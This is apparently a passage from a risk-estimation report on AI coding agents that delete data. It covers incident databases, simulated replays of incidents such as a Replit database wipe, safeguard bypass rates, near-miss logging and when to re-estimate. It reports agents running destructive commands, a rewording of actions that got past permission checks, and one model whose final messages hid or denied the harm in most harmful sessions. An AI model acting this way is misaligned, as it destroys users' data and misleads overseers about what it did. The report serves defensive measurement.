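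Halamish and Tokarev report that in almost all the deletions, a coding agent had access to a shell or code repository and ran without a confirmation step. That access can't explain much, since coding agents normally have it whether or not anything goes wrong. The missing confirmation step is more informative, but only if confirmation is common in ordinary sessions, and they have no comparison group to check this. They also call the damage "usually irreversible" without counting recoveries, and they leave the recovery out of their account of PocketOS.

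| Collection | Review (L) | Reach (E) | Recovery (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Autonomy level; safeguard performance missing from 80% of records | Tool access unknown in every record | Poorly covered |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Missing confirmation steps in deletions | Shell or repository access, but no count of usable credentials | No count |

The earlier study of 290 reports has better data on recovery, but no collection covers all three factors well. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the main databases lack activity logs because they rely on news and voluntary reports. Even the basic facts need checking. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* compared 253 incident records with more detailed sources and corrected 76.

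Growth in reports is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to greater autonomy. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* counts 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times the 2025 rate. If agent use grew more than sevenfold, the rate per session may have fallen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incident counts by a proxy for use and adjusting for public attention, measured by Google searches. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that usage data is unavailable for most kinds of AI harm, and treats database counts as a lower bound.

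### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

Even a sound odds ratio can't show what would happen if someone changed the condition. *Hacking is not random* (Vasek, 2014) found that web servers with outdated software were less likely to be hacked than up-to-date ones. But among WordPress sites that had already been hacked, those that updated were hacked again about half as often as those that didn't, so the first result alone would be a poor reason to stop updating.

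Replaying an incident lets researchers change a condition directly. ROGUE-AI, the system in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turns an incident report into two offline simulations, one with the hazard blamed for the harm and a matched control that lacks only that hazard. In the Replit case, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests is a natural way to check the fix. The tests wipe the live database in the incident version but use a temporary database in the control. After each session, a program checks whether the live database's records are still there.

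Across 108 replications, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards caused the harm, although in seven replications the control differed in other ways. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. Individual cases can still depend heavily on the model. Overall, the models wiped the Replit records in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of 60 repeated runs.

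These rates apply only once an agent has encountered a hazard. If hazards like these occur in one session in 500, and an agent makes the mistake a quarter of the time, one session in 2,000 is harmful. A company would have to use its own logs to find how often the hazards occur. The replications also cover only hazards that someone reported, and many concern leaks or payments, so the published average is not an attempt rate for deletions.

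Replaying the same incident with and without a safeguard could estimate L, the harm rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. In one replication, a supplier changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended only on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it also depended on a fingerprint of the description. The estimated L for the fingerprint check is therefore 0, but with so few sessions the true value could be as high as about 0.18.

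Safeguards that involve people are harder to replay. The five models caused no harm in 135 sessions where a simulated user confirmed actions, but that user approved only what the task had asked for. Anthropic's testers, by comparison, rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. Automatic checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions, let harm through in 4% of sessions. That rose to 28% in a smaller set of replications where the researchers changed the form of the action to get around the check.

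A company could estimate E with the same method by replaying a near-disaster with a full-access login, a read-only login and no login. The results would include any extra attempts the agent made after a refusal, which a credential audit can't measure. To estimate M, the company would need to copy its backup arrangements into the simulation and try to restore the data after each deletion.

Twelve of the 108 replications never produced the reported harm, even with older models and repairs to the simulation. Seven of these involved destructive or cloud operations, and their incident reports included the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

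### Attempts that did no damage

A near miss is an attempt that someone blocked, that reached nothing valuable, or that a backup reversed. The estimate for the company with 20 attempts a year predicts how many there should be of each:

| How the attempt ends | Expected per year | Factor it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Review stops it | 2.6 | L |
| It runs but reaches nothing valuable | 16.0 | E |
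| It destroys valuable data, which someone restores | 0.9 | M |
| It causes a permanent loss | 0.5 | M |

A list of permanent losses would include only about one attempt in 40, so recording every attempt allows a much faster check. If the company is right that A is 20 attempts a year, it will record between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years. A count of 45 would show that its estimate was too low, even if nobody had lost a file.

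Srivastava and Sah recommend logging near misses so that organisations can distinguish how often failures happen from how likely a failure is to do harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for simple reporting channels and warns against treating near misses as isolated anecdotes. Automatic logs are still better for counting. *The Agent Incident Registry* cites NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, whose reports can't show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common.

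A proposed industry scheme, SAFE, may eventually provide some shared data. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report certain near misses and preserve the agent's tool calls, permissions and credentials. The incidents Axios lists involve unauthorized access and leaks, so the scheme might not cover an agent that deletes its own user's database.

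### What to record for each attempt

The record should be short enough for software to fill in most of it:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time, session, task, and exact model and software versions | Groups attempts and dates the estimate |
| Full command, its real target, and whether the user wanted it | A |
| Permission mode, reviewer and decision | L |
| Fingerprint of the credential, its powers, and how the agent got it | E |
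| State of the target before and after | Confirms whether a loss occurred |
| Newest surviving copy, its age, and the result and duration of the restore | M |
| Final outcome, including "blocked" and "restored" | Keeps near misses in the count |

Every field needs a separate "unknown" value, because a blank can look like "no". The company should fill in the same fields for a random sample of ordinary risky commands, which can serve as the comparison group in a case-control check.

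Evidence of the outcome has to come from the affected system, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Logs are more dependable, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases, includes none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. But logs can expire. Ezell and colleagues cite a default retention period of 30 days at Anthropic in 2025, so a company that finds damage two months later may need to have kept its own copy.

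### When to estimate again

| Trigger | Factors affected | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A, the chance that the agent looks for another key, and L if the reviewer also changes | Replays and planted-command tests |
| Changed default permission mode | L | Count of attempts by kind of review |
| New connector | E, and possibly A | Credential audit |
| Changed deletion policy at a host | M | Deletion of a throwaway database |
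| Failed restore test | M | Repair and a full restore; check losses since the last successful test |

Replays are cheap enough to run for every new model, since running one model through the ROGUE-AI collection cost between $0.54 and $47. The researchers later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and got results on 63 replications. It caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. Another 30 gave no result because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

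Vendors announce some triggers. Anthropic said in October that it would email administrators of enterprise accounts before making auto mode their organisations' default. Railway announced its deletion delay in a changelog, which someone at a customer company would have had to read to learn of the change. Developers can add connectors without telling anyone, so a periodic scan is needed to find them.

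Outdated values can make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose a company with ten attempts a year made its estimate in February, when a quarter of attempts ran in bypass mode and people approved the rest by hand. By October, auto mode had replaced manual approval, and a new connector had raised E from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Estimate | A | L | E | M | Permanent losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
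| February | 10 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| October, with only L updated | 10 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| October, with L and E updated | 10 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| October, while backups are broken | 10 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 |

The February estimate is about a third too low by October. Updating only L lowers it further, to a quarter of the correct figure, because the company then accounts for better review but not for the new connector. If a restore test fails and the repair takes a month, the company can expect 0.11 permanent losses in that month, about 40% of what it would normally expect in a year.
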